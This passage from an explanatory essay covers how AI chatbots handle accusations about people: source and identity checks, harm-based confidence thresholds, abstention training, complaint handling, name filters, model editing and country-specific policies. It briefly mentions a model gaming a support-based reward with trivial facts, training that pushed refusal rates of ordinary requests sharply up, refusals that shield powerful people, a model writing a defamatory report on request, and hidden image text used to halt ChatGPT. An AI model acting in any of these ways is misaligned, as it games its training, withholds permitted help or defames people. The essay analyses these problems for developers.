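The model should then compare every claim in its draft with the page it plans to cite, and check that the page supports the claim rather than just containing the right words. The solar company Wolf River Electric says in its lawsuit that Google cited four sources for the false claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. One was a newspaper article that mentioned Wolf River but did not identify it as a defendant. To check that source properly, a model would need to look for whom the attorney general had sued.

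Even a good support check can't replace the identity check, because an article about the builder does support the sentence "A was convicted of fraud" if "A" is only a name. The claim under review should include details that identify A, such as profession and employer. Automatic checkers can also miss claims. The program that split Google's overviews into claims found only 83% of the facts that human reviewers identified, so a developer should separately check any sentence that mentions a crime.

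Before reporting a conviction, the model must also look for later events, including an appeal, a pardon or an acquittal at a retrial. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted hundreds of post office operators of theft, fraud or false accounting, often because faulty accounting software showed shortfalls that did not exist. Parliament overturned most of those convictions in 2024. Newspaper articles about the trials are still online, so a model that quotes one accurately could still tell a user that an innocent person is a thief.

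Chatbots can give outdated answers even about changes much more prominent than the outcome of a court case. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that an assistant still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. If a model can't find out how a case ended, it should tell the user.

If a claim passes these checks, the model should state in the same sentence who reported it, when, and whether it is a charge, a finding or a conviction. If the claim fails, the model should leave it out instead of adding "may", which would still cast suspicion on A. In the 1-in-4 case, the model could say it can't confirm whether A has a criminal record and explain how to check A's professional standing.

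The model should not volunteer that another person with the same name has a conviction, because the user might still suspect A. But if the user asks about the 2019 case, the model should explain that the defendant was a builder and appears to be someone else. It should also be able to tell a user who asks about the builder what the court decided. The full procedure takes extra searches and time, but a developer can reserve it for drafts that contain a damaging claim.

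### Training and testing the checks

Developers have had some success in training models to find support for their answers. In 2022 DeepMind published GopherCite, a model that backed its answers with exact quotations from web pages. The researchers trained it on people's judgements of which answers were better and which had stronger support. On one set of questions that people had typed into Google, raters found 80% of its answers plausible and supported. When the model declined the third of the questions where its confidence was lowest, this rose to 90% of the answers it gave. The researchers warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false.

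For claims about people, the reward should also depend on whether the model has the right person. For example, a developer could give 1 point for a supported claim about the right person, 0 for leaving a claim out, -9 for an unsupported claim, and -99 for attributing a crime to the wrong person. Under the threshold rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, the -99 penalty makes an accusation worthwhile only when the model is more than 99% sure it has the right person. If the model named A with a 1-in-4 chance of being right, it would lose 74 points on average.

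A model could exploit this scheme by filling its answers with trivial facts that are easy to support. Capping the points per answer would reduce that incentive. Misleading omissions are a more serious danger. "Prosecutors charged A with fraud in 2018" can match its source even if a jury acquitted A in 2019. Each training question therefore needs a list of facts that the answer must include if it mentions the accusation.

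The automatic checker that awards the points will make mistakes too. When Agnoli and colleagues compared their checker with human judgements of 100 statements, the results differed on 19, usually because the checker rejected statements people thought the source supported. Such a checker would teach a model to leave out some true claims, but one that was too lenient would teach it to overstate accusations, which is worse for the people it describes. Developers should have people review a sample of the accusations the checker accepts.

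A useful test set would include the people models are most likely to mistake for criminals, such as namesakes, victims, witnesses and reporters like Martin Bernklau. A developer could write a court report about a fictional defendant, victim, witness, expert, lawyer and reporter, all named, then ask the model whether each has a conviction. Using fictional people would avoid new accusations against real ones and prevent the model from answering from its training data.

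The developer could then rotate the six names so that each appears once in every role. That makes six versions of the report and 36 questions about whether a person has a conviction. The correct answer is yes for only six of them, so a model that always answered no would be right 83% of the time. The developer should therefore score the questions about defendants separately. Rotating the names would also show whether the model is more likely to treat people with certain names as criminals.

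Other tests should use a simulated search engine, which could return pages about several people with the same name, or rank an old report of a conviction above the news that an appeal court had overturned it. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists sourcing errors, including made-up links and claims about sources that readers can't verify. Developers should add accusations against the wrong person as a separate category, because the average across all sourcing errors could improve even as those accusations became more common.

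## When should a model decline to make a claim about someone?

Even after a careful search, a model may not know whether an accusation is true. The more harm a mistake would do, the surer the model should be before making a claim. It might need to be 99% sure before telling a user that an accountant has a fraud conviction, but may need to be only slightly more than 50% sure before saying what year the accountant qualified.

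### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a true accusation is worth B to the user, a false one costs C, mostly to the person accused, and leaving the accusation out costs nothing. If the model has a chance p of being right, stating the accusation is worth, on average,

pB − (1 − p)C,

which is above zero only when p is greater than C/(B + C). If B is 1 and C is 99, the model must be more than 99% sure. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule for tests has the same form, but here C measures harm to a person instead of lost points. The idea is much older than chatbots. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, credit C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a recognition system should reject an input instead of risking an error.

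The figures below are only illustrations, and the ratio of C to B is what matters.

| Claim | B | C | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A qualified in 2009 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A's professional body gave A a warning | 1 | 19 | 95% |
| A has a conviction for fraud | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| The same claim, in a leaflet for 500 neighbours | 1 | 999 | 99.9% |
| M, the minister, took a bribe | 10 | 190 | 95% |
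| People have accused M of taking a bribe, but nobody has proved it | 10 | 90 | 90% |

A false claim does more harm when the accusation is graver. For private people, that harm is also larger relative to the benefit of stating a true claim. A politician accused of taking a bribe can respond on television, and voters have a strong interest in knowing about a real bribe. A private professional has no such platform, and the model's answer may be all that a prospective client ever reads about them.

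A larger audience raises the threshold when it includes people who have no use for the claim, as with the leaflet. But if 1,000 people ask about M, the benefit of a true answer and the harm of a false one both grow about a thousandfold, so their ratio stays the same and the threshold does not rise.

A curious neighbour gains little from learning about someone's 30-year-old conviction for theft. If sharing a claim has no benefit, a model shouldn't volunteer it, however confident it is that the claim is true.

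A developer could add its expected legal costs. For each country, it would multiply the chance of a claim there by the average cost of dealing with one, and then add up the results. If the total is F for a false accusation and T for a true one, the threshold becomes

(C + F)/(B − T + C + F).

In the United States, T is close to zero for a claim about a minister, because the minister has to prove that the claim is false. In England, the developer could lose to M even if M took the bribe, because the developer can't prove the bribe happened. T and F are therefore about the same. If both are 5, M's threshold rises from 95% to 97.5%. If both are 10, it reaches 100%, and the model could never make the claim. Evidence good enough to convince a court would lower T again. It isn't obvious how to include a possible prison sentence in this calculation.

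### The cost of silence

Leaving an accusation out is not always free. If A really does have a conviction for fraud, a user who never hears about it might hand over their savings. Silence does this damage only when the accusation is true. If the damage is S, the threshold falls to

C/(B + C + S).

With B at 1, C at 99 and S at 32, the model needs to be only 75% sure to accuse someone. One in four of the people it accused at that level of confidence would be innocent, which is hard to accept when the user could check. If the model instead explains how to look A up in the professional register, the user is much less likely to lose the money. S might then fall to 2, which would raise the threshold back to about 97%. A developer should therefore make abstentions more useful before it lets a model accuse people on weaker evidence.

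Training can discourage a model from abstaining on questions it usually answers correctly. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on teaching models to abstain, varies the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's own attempts at a question succeed. The reward is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all do. A developer would still need to penalize false accusations more heavily than other errors.

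Under any of these thresholds, the model should leave out A's conviction, because in the earlier example it was right about only 47% of the accountants it described as convicted. It should also leave out the claim that M took a bribe, because nobody outside the affair knows whether it happened. But if a search finds reliable reports of the accusation, the model can be well over 90% confident that people have accused M and that nobody has proved the accusation. It should tell the user both.

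### When the model's confidence is wrong

The formula works only if p is roughly right, and p is least reliable for people like A. Terven and colleagues kept one model's answers fixed and trained a separate checker to estimate the probability that each was correct. The checker released an answer only if its estimate exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 85%, no more than 15% of released answers should be wrong. The error rate was 11.3% on new questions from the quiz collection used in training, but 33.8% on a different collection.

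The second figure is rough, because the checker released answers to only about 4% of 500 questions, and the automatic grading sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. Both collections contained short factual questions in English, and questions about an obscure person's criminal record differ from them far more than the two collections differ from each other. A developer will also rarely have an answer key for such questions. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a developer would have to check about 300 of a model's most confident accusations and find no mistakes to confirm that at least 99% of them are true.

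Telling a model about the stakes does not reliably make it decline to answer when it should. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, warned 11 leading models of the time that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. On questions in mathematics, medicine and science, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% wrong.

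Training with penalties worked better. On logic puzzles, moderate penalties cut a small model's wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%. A penalty of 20 made it abstain on everything, so a developer can't expect training with a penalty of 99 to produce a careful model. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on mathematics with a penalty that varied from question to question. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points for models trained separately on each penalty. This matters because C differs for every claim and person.

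It is probably safer to estimate confidence first and apply the threshold in a separate step, as Terven and colleagues did. For accusations against private people, a developer could go further and require evidence instead of a confidence score. The model would then state such an accusation only from a source it has matched to the right person, never from memory.

The harm to the subject is also very different from the developer's legal costs. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, lists no decision or fine over ChatGPT's false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. A developer that counted only its own costs would have treated one of the worst known false accusations as a cheap mistake. It would also be more careful about people rich enough to sue than about everyone else.

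### Leaving out a claim without refusing the request

The threshold applies to each claim separately. Suppose a draft biography of A contains nine ordinary facts and the fraud conviction. The model assigns a 98% probability to each ordinary fact and 47% to the conviction. A mistake in one of the ordinary facts would do 4 units of harm.

| Answer | Expected value |
|---|---|
| State all ten claims | −43.9 |
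| State the nine ordinary facts and leave out the conviction | 8.1 |
| Refuse the request | 0 |

A model can protect A by leaving out the one sentence that accuses A and giving the rest of the answer. Refusing to answer protects A just as well, but it also withholds everything useful. Refusing is still much better than accusing A, which helps to explain why cautious developers train models to refuse.

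If the user asked only for a biography, the model should leave the conviction out without comment, because mentioning the gap would raise the suspicion it was trying to avoid. If the user asked about convictions, the model should say that it doesn't know. It should use the same wording whether or not it has a weak reason for suspicion. If it told users "I don't know of any convictions" about most people but "I can't discuss that" about a few, users would soon learn that the second reply meant the model suspected a conviction.

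### Questions, complaints and stories

A model asked "Is it true that A was convicted of fraud?" can report what it found or admit that it doesn't know. "How long was A's sentence for fraud?" presupposes a conviction, and a model might answer it based on confidence about how long such sentences usually are. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates confidence in an answer from whether the question has an answer, and reports that neither score is enough alone. For the models it tested, a threshold on answerability alone could not guarantee an error rate below 31%. The model should therefore check whether A was convicted before it looks for the length of the sentence.

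When a user wants help with a complaint or a bad review, the model usually can't verify the facts the user supplies, and it doesn't need to, any more than a friend helping with a letter would. It should avoid making the accusation stronger than the user's account. If the user says a builder took £2,000 in March and never came back, the model shouldn't write "The builder is a thief", because that adds a claim about intent that the user may be unable to prove. The model should ask what the user saw, leave out rumours and include the facts behind any opinion. Including those facts also helps with the defence of honest opinion in English law.

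A model should also consider who will read the text. A regulator can investigate a complaint, but neighbours who receive an email calling a handyman a thief can only decide whether to believe it. A model can help write both, but it should require stronger evidence for the email.

People describing an abuser are among the users who most need help, and they often have no proof. The model should not question their account as a court would. Nobody else normally sees what the user types, so the person accused faces little risk at that stage, while a refusal could leave the user without help. The model can listen, explain where to find support, and help the user write down dates and events for the police or a lawyer. If the user wants to name the abuser on a public fundraising page, the model should explain the legal risk, offer a version that tells the user's story without the name, and let the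 user decide.

Satire is safe when no reasonable reader would take it as fact. A model can make a point about corruption with a sketch in which M hides banknotes in a talking fridge, without claiming that anything happened. A realistic press release announcing M's arrest is riskier, because someone can share it without the context that shows it is a joke. Fiction about invented people is safe unless readers would recognise a real person in a character.

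A model should not make an accusation against someone just because the user calls it satire or a writing exercise. Some models make accusations even without that excuse. In *HarmProfile* (2026), a test of harmful outputs, a user asked for a "defamatory report" accusing a famous businessman of deliberately poisoning a water supply, and the open model Qwen3.6-35B wrote it. The report used the word "allegedly", although the accusation came only from the user.

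A journalist's research calls for more detail than most requests. A reporter investigating M needs to know who made the accusation, when, and which documents might support it, and needs to see even the leads that turn out to be wrong. The model can't confirm that the user is a journalist, but it can give leads with their sources and keep them separate from established facts, which would also be a reasonable answer for a voter. A user's claim to be a reporter would not make it reasonable to assemble a file of rumours about A.

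### Can a filter tell these requests apart?

Many developers use guardrails, which are separate programs that check conversations against written rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guardrails and leading models do this. Defamation was one of its ten subjects, with 30 scenarios that included a harsh restaurant review, a comic roast of a public figure, a teenager accusing a coach of selling steroids, and a retraction after a newsletter named the wrong burglary suspect.

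Each system read a list of rules and a conversation with a chatbot, and had to identify exactly which rules the chatbot had broken. GPT-5.5, the best system overall, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and 12.9% when the rules used unfamiliar, invented legal concepts. These figures cover all ten subjects. The standard was strict because a typical case had about six broken rules and missing one counted as failure. Newer models may do better.

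GPT-5.5 often reacted to words that resembled a rule without checking who held the view or whether the chatbot had rejected it, a mistake that is especially relevant to defamation. In one conversation, the chatbot mentioned that some people might credit an AI as a co-author and then explained that guidelines do not allow it, but GPT-5.5 treated this as an endorsement. The same mistake could lead a guardrail to block "Some parents accused the coach, but an inquiry cleared him", which is the kind of answer a careful model should give.

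Zhang and colleagues tested whether a system can apply rules about accusations. Because they used fictional people, their test doesn't show whether the system can distinguish true accusations from false ones. It also doesn't measure how often chatbots refuse reasonable questions.

### How refusals vary by language and country

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) tested 14 models by asking them to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. The models refused in only 3.3% of about 156,000 answers, but refusals varied by model, language and the person's country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about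 people from the United States and other developed countries. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese.

The models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. Some of the refusals stated that the model had no information about the person, which is good behaviour. Noels and colleagues also looked for silent omissions. For 9% of the people in one group of 310 from developed countries, GPT-4o failed to mention a crime that at least 80% of the models had reported. These omissions could be excessive caution, but agreement between models is weak evidence of a crime because they are trained on much the same text.

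More recent work supports part of this pattern. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests, changing only the country. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the request concerned China. In Chinese, they also tended to change the subject instead of refusing openly. But *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), which used a different set of politically sensitive prompts, found that the country in a prompt had no effect on refusals. Both studies included requests that had little to do with accusations against individuals, so neither can settle how models treat questions about people.

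Training can also make a model refuse far more than its developer intended, as it did with the Apertus models. Xu and colleagues' results for each training stage show that most of the increase came when the models learned to prefer better answers over worse ones. That stage raised the refusal rate from 7.6% to 79.0% in the smaller model and from 24.7% to 67.6% in the larger one. A developer that tests only the finished model would not know which stage to fix.

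### Do refusals protect the powerful?

Companies can lose lawsuits over their models' answers but rarely over refusals. Liu and colleagues note that intermediaries tend to remove too much when the law punishes them only for allowing too much. Politicians and billionaires can afford lawyers, so a cautious developer has the most reason to make its model refuse questions about them, even though they are the people the public most needs to discuss. The public may not notice, because only the user who asked sees the refusal. Blocking a powerful person's name altogether also hides true reports about that person.

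This is a good objection to refusals and to thresholds based on legal costs, but it is much weaker against a threshold based on harm. For equally grave claims, a harm-based threshold is lower for M than for A, because the public has more to gain from a true answer about a minister. It also never requires the model to stay silent about the affair. The model can report who accused M, what evidence they gave and how M replied, and it declines only to declare M guilty. Voters lose little, since a model with no evidence of its own would only be guessing.

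A developer can check whether its model favours powerful people by writing equally well-documented reports about fictional ministers, business leaders, nurses and shopkeepers, and asking the model the same questions about each. If the model refuses more often about the ministers, the developer has trained it to protect people because of their status rather than to protect their reputations.

The objection is still partly right. A rich person who uses lawsuits to keep accusations out of newspapers also keeps them out of the sources a model relies on, so the model will have little to report whatever threshold it uses. But if the lawsuits are on the public record, the model can tell the user about them.

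## What should happen after someone reports a false answer?

A developer that receives a credible complaint should stop the false claim within a day or two, measure how often the model repeats it, and test again after every update. It should not block the person's name. Once the complaint arrives, the developer can no longer say it didn't know about the claim, and it may lose some of its legal defences.

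### What a complaint changes in law

In the United States, reporting a false answer can help a public figure prove actual malice. Adams, the judge in *Starbuck v. Google*, noted that courts have inferred malice from a refusal to retract a false statement. Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required Starbuck to explain this so early in the case, but which fixes work may matter a lot at trial.

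In England, a website operator can lose its defence for users' posts if it mishandles a complaint and the claimant can't identify the poster. An Indian intermediary risks its safe harbour if it ignores a court order or government notice. In the European Union, a host can lose its exemption from liability once a complaint makes it aware of illegal content, and the GDPR requires companies to deal with requests to correct personal data. In Germany, a claimant can demand a signed promise not to repeat the statement, and sue if the developer refuses.

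| Rule | What a valid notice contains | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US defamation law | No general form, though some states have rules on asking for a correction | None in general |
| England, website operators | Name and email address, the statement, where it is on the site, what it means, why it is defamatory and what is wrong with it, and confirmation that the complainant can't identify the poster | 48 hours for each step, not counting weekends and public holidays |
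| India, intermediaries | A court order or government notice | 3 hours |
| EU, GDPR | No set form, but the company can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts | Without undue delay; one month to report what it has done, or three for complex requests |
| EU, hosting services | Reasons, exact location, name and email address, and a statement of good faith | Promptly, with no fixed period |
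| Germany, letter before an injunction | No set form, but it should identify the statement | Whatever reasonable period the letter sets, often a week or less |

The English requirements come from section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 and *The Defamation (Operators of Websites) Regulations 2013*. India shortened its time limit from 36 hours to three in February 2026. SCC Online (2026) lists defamation among the grounds for the new limit. An ordinary user's grievance has a separate deadline of seven days, according to the law firm Freshfields.

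The English and Indian deadlines are for companies that carry other people's words, so they probably don't apply to an answer generated by the developer's own model. They could apply if a user published a conversation on a page the developer hosts. The rules are also designed for statements with a fixed location, which a chatbot's answer doesn't have, so a copy of the answer with the question, the date and the product's name is more useful than a web address.

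Two parts of the English regulations would still suit a developer. An operator that receives an incomplete notice must explain the requirements to the sender within 48 hours. If the same person posts much the same accusation again after two removals, the operator must take it down within 48 hours of the next complaint, without consulting the poster. A developer could likewise prioritize a falsehood that has come back.

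### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off any conversation involving the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the news anchor David Faber and the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza. A filter outside the model checked its output and stopped any reply that contained one of these names. 404 Media found that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also stopped the reply, presumably because the model wrote out the name.

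A name filter is quick to install and stops every accusation that uses the exact name, including new ones. But OpenAI's filter did not cover its API, the service through which other companies build products on its models, so users of those products could still receive the false answers. A filter on one spelling would also miss the same name in Cyrillic or Arabic script.

The filter affects everyone with the same name. As Ars Technica pointed out, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Outsiders could also use blocked names to disrupt ChatGPT. One researcher stopped a conversation by hiding "David Mayer" in faint lettering in an image, and a website could have included a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

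OpenAI lifted the block on the name David Mayer within days and said that a tool had flagged it for privacy protection by mistake. The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* describes a theatre professor in Manchester with that name, who had suffered for years because a Chechen rebel had used it as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the block had anything to do with him. If it did, it was a poor remedy, because it also prevented ChatGPT from explaining that he was not the rebel.

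Some of the blocked people had apparently not asked to be blocked, and Zittrain said he had not. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, objected that a company could defame people and then send them "into the Internet abyss with little recourse". Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called the blocks perhaps the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats, but not a sensible or lasting one. It argued that liability should fall on users who publish an answer without checking it. That would leave A, the accountant with the invented fraud conviction, without a remedy against a client who reads the answer, publishes nothing and hires someone else.

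Robby Starbuck's earlier lawsuit against Meta shows how blocking a chatbot from answering questions about a person can allegedly fail. According to his complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta's chatbot eventually refused written questions that named him. But when he asked it in April 2025 who had changed diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply, it named him, and in its next reply it again linked him to the Capitol riot. The chatbot's voice feature also lacked an effective block and told a colleague that he had pleaded guilty to a crime. Starbuck also objected that a refusal makes users wonder what he did to get his name banned. Meta settled before a court tested these allegations.

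### What replaced OpenAI's blocks?

People can now ask OpenAI to keep inaccurate, excessive or outdated information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, the company asks for the details that appear, links to specific chats, the reasons for the request, and proof of identity. Staff then weigh privacy against the public interest, considering factors such as the person's public role, the age of the information and the outcome of any criminal case.

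This is a better policy than blocking names without explanation, but it didn't simply replace the blocks, because OpenAI already had a removal form in 2024. That year, The Decoder reported OpenAI's warning that a request did not guarantee removal. OpenAI has not explained how it now keeps a claim out of an answer, and there is no known public account of what happened to the other five names. The link requirement is also awkward for A, who may have only a client's description of what the chatbot wrote.

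### Blocking a claim about a person

A narrower filter would detect answers that mention both A and the alleged conviction, and have the model rewrite them without the allegation. The user would still learn about A's qualifications.

A filter that searches for A's name near the word "fraud" will miss "A cheated clients" and the same accusation in German. It will also block "A has never been convicted of fraud". A second language model can check whether a sentence makes the accusation in any wording or language, but it will make some mistakes. It will also let through a new accusation of theft unless the developer blocks all unsourced accusations of crime against A. Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so the system must hold back each sentence until the check is complete.

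A claim filter affects namesakes less than a name filter does, but it can still block true statements about them. In the earlier example, a builder who shared A's name did have a fraud conviction. The filter therefore needs A's profession and employer as well as the name.

### Correcting the answer through retrieval

The developer can store a short, verified note about A and give it to the model whenever a question concerns A. The note might read, "A is an accountant and not the builder a court convicted in 2019." A capable model can apply such a note to differently worded questions and in other languages. The developer can also make the model search for reliable sources before it answers.

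Starbuck's complaint against Meta includes answers that ChatGPT and Grok gave after searching news reports and court records. Both rejected the riot accusation and traced it to Meta's chatbot. But Starbuck chose these examples, and he had been publicly denying the accusation for months, so the searches could find his denials. A search about A may find nothing. Searching can even lead a chatbot to repeat a false accusation, as Bing did with the one against Turley.

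Retrieval fails when the system doesn't recognise the subject. A question about "that accountant opposite the station" may not bring up A's note. A voice feature or another company's product may not have access to the notes. If the system matches people by name alone, it could also use A's note to tell a user that the builder has no conviction. The model should use the note only when it is relevant, so that it doesn't deny a claim the user hasn't raised.

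### Changing the model itself

The other remedies change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues showed how to replace a single fact. They treated part of one layer as a memory in which a pattern of activity for a subject, k, leads to a pattern carrying information about that subject. If W is the layer's table of weights, the edit produces a new table, W′, for which

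W′k = v*,

where v* is the pattern that leads to the new fact. The method chooses W′ so that it disturbs other subjects as little as possible. In this way they made a model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome.

The edit works in one direction, so if the developer changes how the model completes "A was convicted of", the model may still name A when a user asks which local accountants have convictions. Edits also carry over poorly between languages, as Wang and colleagues found in 2023 when they edited models in English or Chinese and tested them in the other. Because k depends heavily on the name, an edit for A will probably affect the builder too. Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits the same year and found that models often failed to update related facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, which is a reason to use retrieval.

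Unlearning trains a model to stop producing certain information while keeping its other abilities. The false claim may not come from any training document, as in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, but the developer can still train against the model's own false answers. Results have been disappointing. In the TOFU benchmark (2024), researchers taught models facts about 200 fictional authors and then tried to make them forget some of those authors, but none of the standard methods they tested worked well.

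Unlearning can also appear to work when it hasn't. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models kept about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but compressing the models to use less memory raised this to 83%. Developers often compress models to save money, so they need to test the version that people use. Lu and Koehn (2024) studied false information that had entered a model in one language and spread to others. To remove it, they had to apply unlearning in both English and the original language. Newer methods may do better, but removing A's supposed conviction from a model may also remove the builder's real one.

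Unlike the other remedies, retraining can reduce a whole type of error, such as mistaking court reporters for defendants. It helps people who have never complained, including namesakes. But it may take months, and the next model may produce a different false claim about A. Starbuck alleges that in December 2024, after Meta had released a newer model, Meta's chatbot was still placing him at the riot.

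For most complaints, the best combination is a claim filter within a day or two, a longer-term retrieval note, and training for patterns that appear in many complaints. James Grimmelmann, an American law professor quoted by Fortune, called preventing false statements "an honestly difficult problem". Fixes are therefore unlikely to be perfect, but a developer can still measure whether one has worked.

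### A workable complaint procedure

Suppose A learns about the false conviction from a client. The developer needs a complaint form for its model's statements about people, one that anyone can use without an account. When Starbuck's lawyer wrote to Meta, a reply from a Facebook support address suggested contacting whoever had posted the content. The form should ask what the answer said, where and when it appeared, and what is false about it. A link or screenshot helps but shouldn't be required.

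The developer then checks who A is, partly to distinguish A from people with the same name. A professional registration number may be enough, and is less intrusive than a passport. This check shouldn't delay a temporary fix for a serious accusation with no source, because an invented conviction is false whoever reports it.

Next, staff try to reproduce the answer. They might write 300 different questions, 50 in each of six languages, including leading questions and some that describe A without giving A's name. They should also test voice features and the API. If 45 of the 300 answers mention a conviction, the rate is 15%. If none do, A may still be right, because the model may have changed since the client used it.

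After the fix, staff run a fresh set of 300 questions. Suppose no answer repeats the accusation. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no repeats would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01,

so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%, in line with the earlier rule of thumb. It applies only to questions like those tested. For any one language, with 50 questions, the bound is about 6%. Even a 1% rate would mean 100 false accusations if 10,000 people asked.

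The test questions must differ in wording. Suppose one wording in 50 always brings back the accusation. A test of 300 different wordings, chosen at random, would miss the problem only about 0.2% of the time. Asking 30 wordings ten times each would also produce 300 answers, but would miss it 55% of the time.

Staff should also ask ordinary questions about A and the builder, to check that the fix hasn't removed true information. They should repeat all these tests whenever the model, the search system or the filter changes. If the falsehood returns, the complaint should reopen automatically, even if A hasn't noticed.

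The developer should keep a record of the complaint, the evidence, the test results and who was responsible for each decision. A claimant could obtain this record and use it to prove that the developer knew the answer was false. But avoiding knowledge is also risky, since the US Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that purposeful avoidance of the truth can help prove actual malice. If the developer tries to fix the error and fails, a record of prompt, competent work is also the best evidence that it was not reckless.

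Finally, the developer should tell A what it found, what it changed, how it tested the change and how to appeal. Meta's lawyer told Starbuck's lawyer that the company had made "enhancements" and considered the matter closed, which gave Starbuck no way to judge whether the fix worked. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* similarly warns that a publicly reported response to an AI incident may never have happened or may not have helped.

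A reply within a few days is realistic. OpenAI (2026) reports that it received 76,626 requests to correct personal data in 2024, denied 1,066 of them and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. But it doesn't separate requests about false answers from routine ones, such as those about account details, so the figures don't show how quickly it corrects a false claim that someone committed a crime.

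### Complaints meant to hide true reports

The builder might also complain and send A's clean professional record as proof. M, the minister accused of taking a bribe, might demand that the chatbot never mention the affair. No developer is known to publish how many complaints turn out to be false, but search engines have received false ones for years. Eugene Volokh has documented dozens of forged court orders that people sent to Google and other companies to get web pages removed. A developer should therefore confirm an order with the court that supposedly issued it.

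OpenAI tells applicants that it assesses accuracy from the information they provide and can't independently investigate disputed facts. That is understandable given the number of requests, but it favours people who can pay someone to prepare a convincing file. For complaints about public figures or criminal records, a reviewer should at least search for the original court record or news report, and look for evidence both for and against the complaint.

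The most useful safeguard is to correct the claim without stopping the model from discussing the subject. If someone complains that a model said they took a bribe, the developer can replace that answer with a sourced account of the accusation that says it is unproven. This is the right answer whether the person is innocent or guilty, so the developer doesn't have to decide which they are. If the model already describes the accusation this way, the person gains nothing by complaining.

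Temporary blocks should expire after perhaps two weeks unless a reviewer confirms them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn people who frequently make plainly unfounded complaints, then stop processing their complaints for a time. A developer could do the same, but it must not penalize people for honestly reporting a falsehood that keeps returning.

Outsiders also need a way to notice abuse. A developer could publish how many requests it received from politicians, companies and private people, and how many it granted, without listing the blocked claims, since that would repeat the accusations. It could also let independent researchers examine a sample in confidence. Users should know that removals happen, too. Google shows a notice on most searches for names in Europe that it may have removed some results, so the notice doesn't reveal who made a request. A developer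 could put a similar notice on its chatbot's help page, where it would cast no suspicion on A.

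## Should a model follow one policy everywhere or adapt to each country?

A developer can apply the same standard of accuracy in every country, because no defamation law requires a model to make false accusations. A single policy is harder to apply to true statements, because some countries forbid true statements that others protect. The best policy is probably to withhold a true statement only where a specific law forbids it, using a filter outside the model, and to contest laws that mainly protect rulers from criticism.

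### Four possible designs

The simplest policy is to follow the strictest rule everywhere. For each kind of statement, the developer finds the most restrictive law in any country it serves and trains its model to obey that law. The developer never needs to know where a user is, and an answer stays lawful if somebody forwards it abroad.

A single policy that obeyed every country's law would add up all their restrictions. Suppose 100 countries each forbid a different 0.5% of the true statements a model could make about politicians. Few people would notice their own country's ban, but a model that obeyed all 100 would leave out half of those statements. Such a policy would also give governments that jail their critics the most influence over what people in other countries read.

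Models may already adapt a little to each country's laws without anyone having planned it. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places, including Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about those five and 14% of those about the others, which included Chile and Japan. Although every request came from Australia, Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand and cited lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarchy a crime.

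The Board asked the models for criticism, not for facts about anyone, and could not tell why they refused. Their training text might contain less criticism of these governments, or safety training might have trained them to treat protests there as dangerous. The models' own explanations don't help, because some cited a policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump. The refusals probably came from the models themselves, because the Board had switched off the cloud providers' filters, so a developer can't fix the problem by changing a setting for one country.

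A developer could instead follow the law of the country where the user is. It could tell the model which country that is and instruct it to apply local law, or train a separate version for each market. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates, possibly with restrictions on content. Someone who worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI makes such versions by training an existing model further, because building a new one for each country would cost too much.

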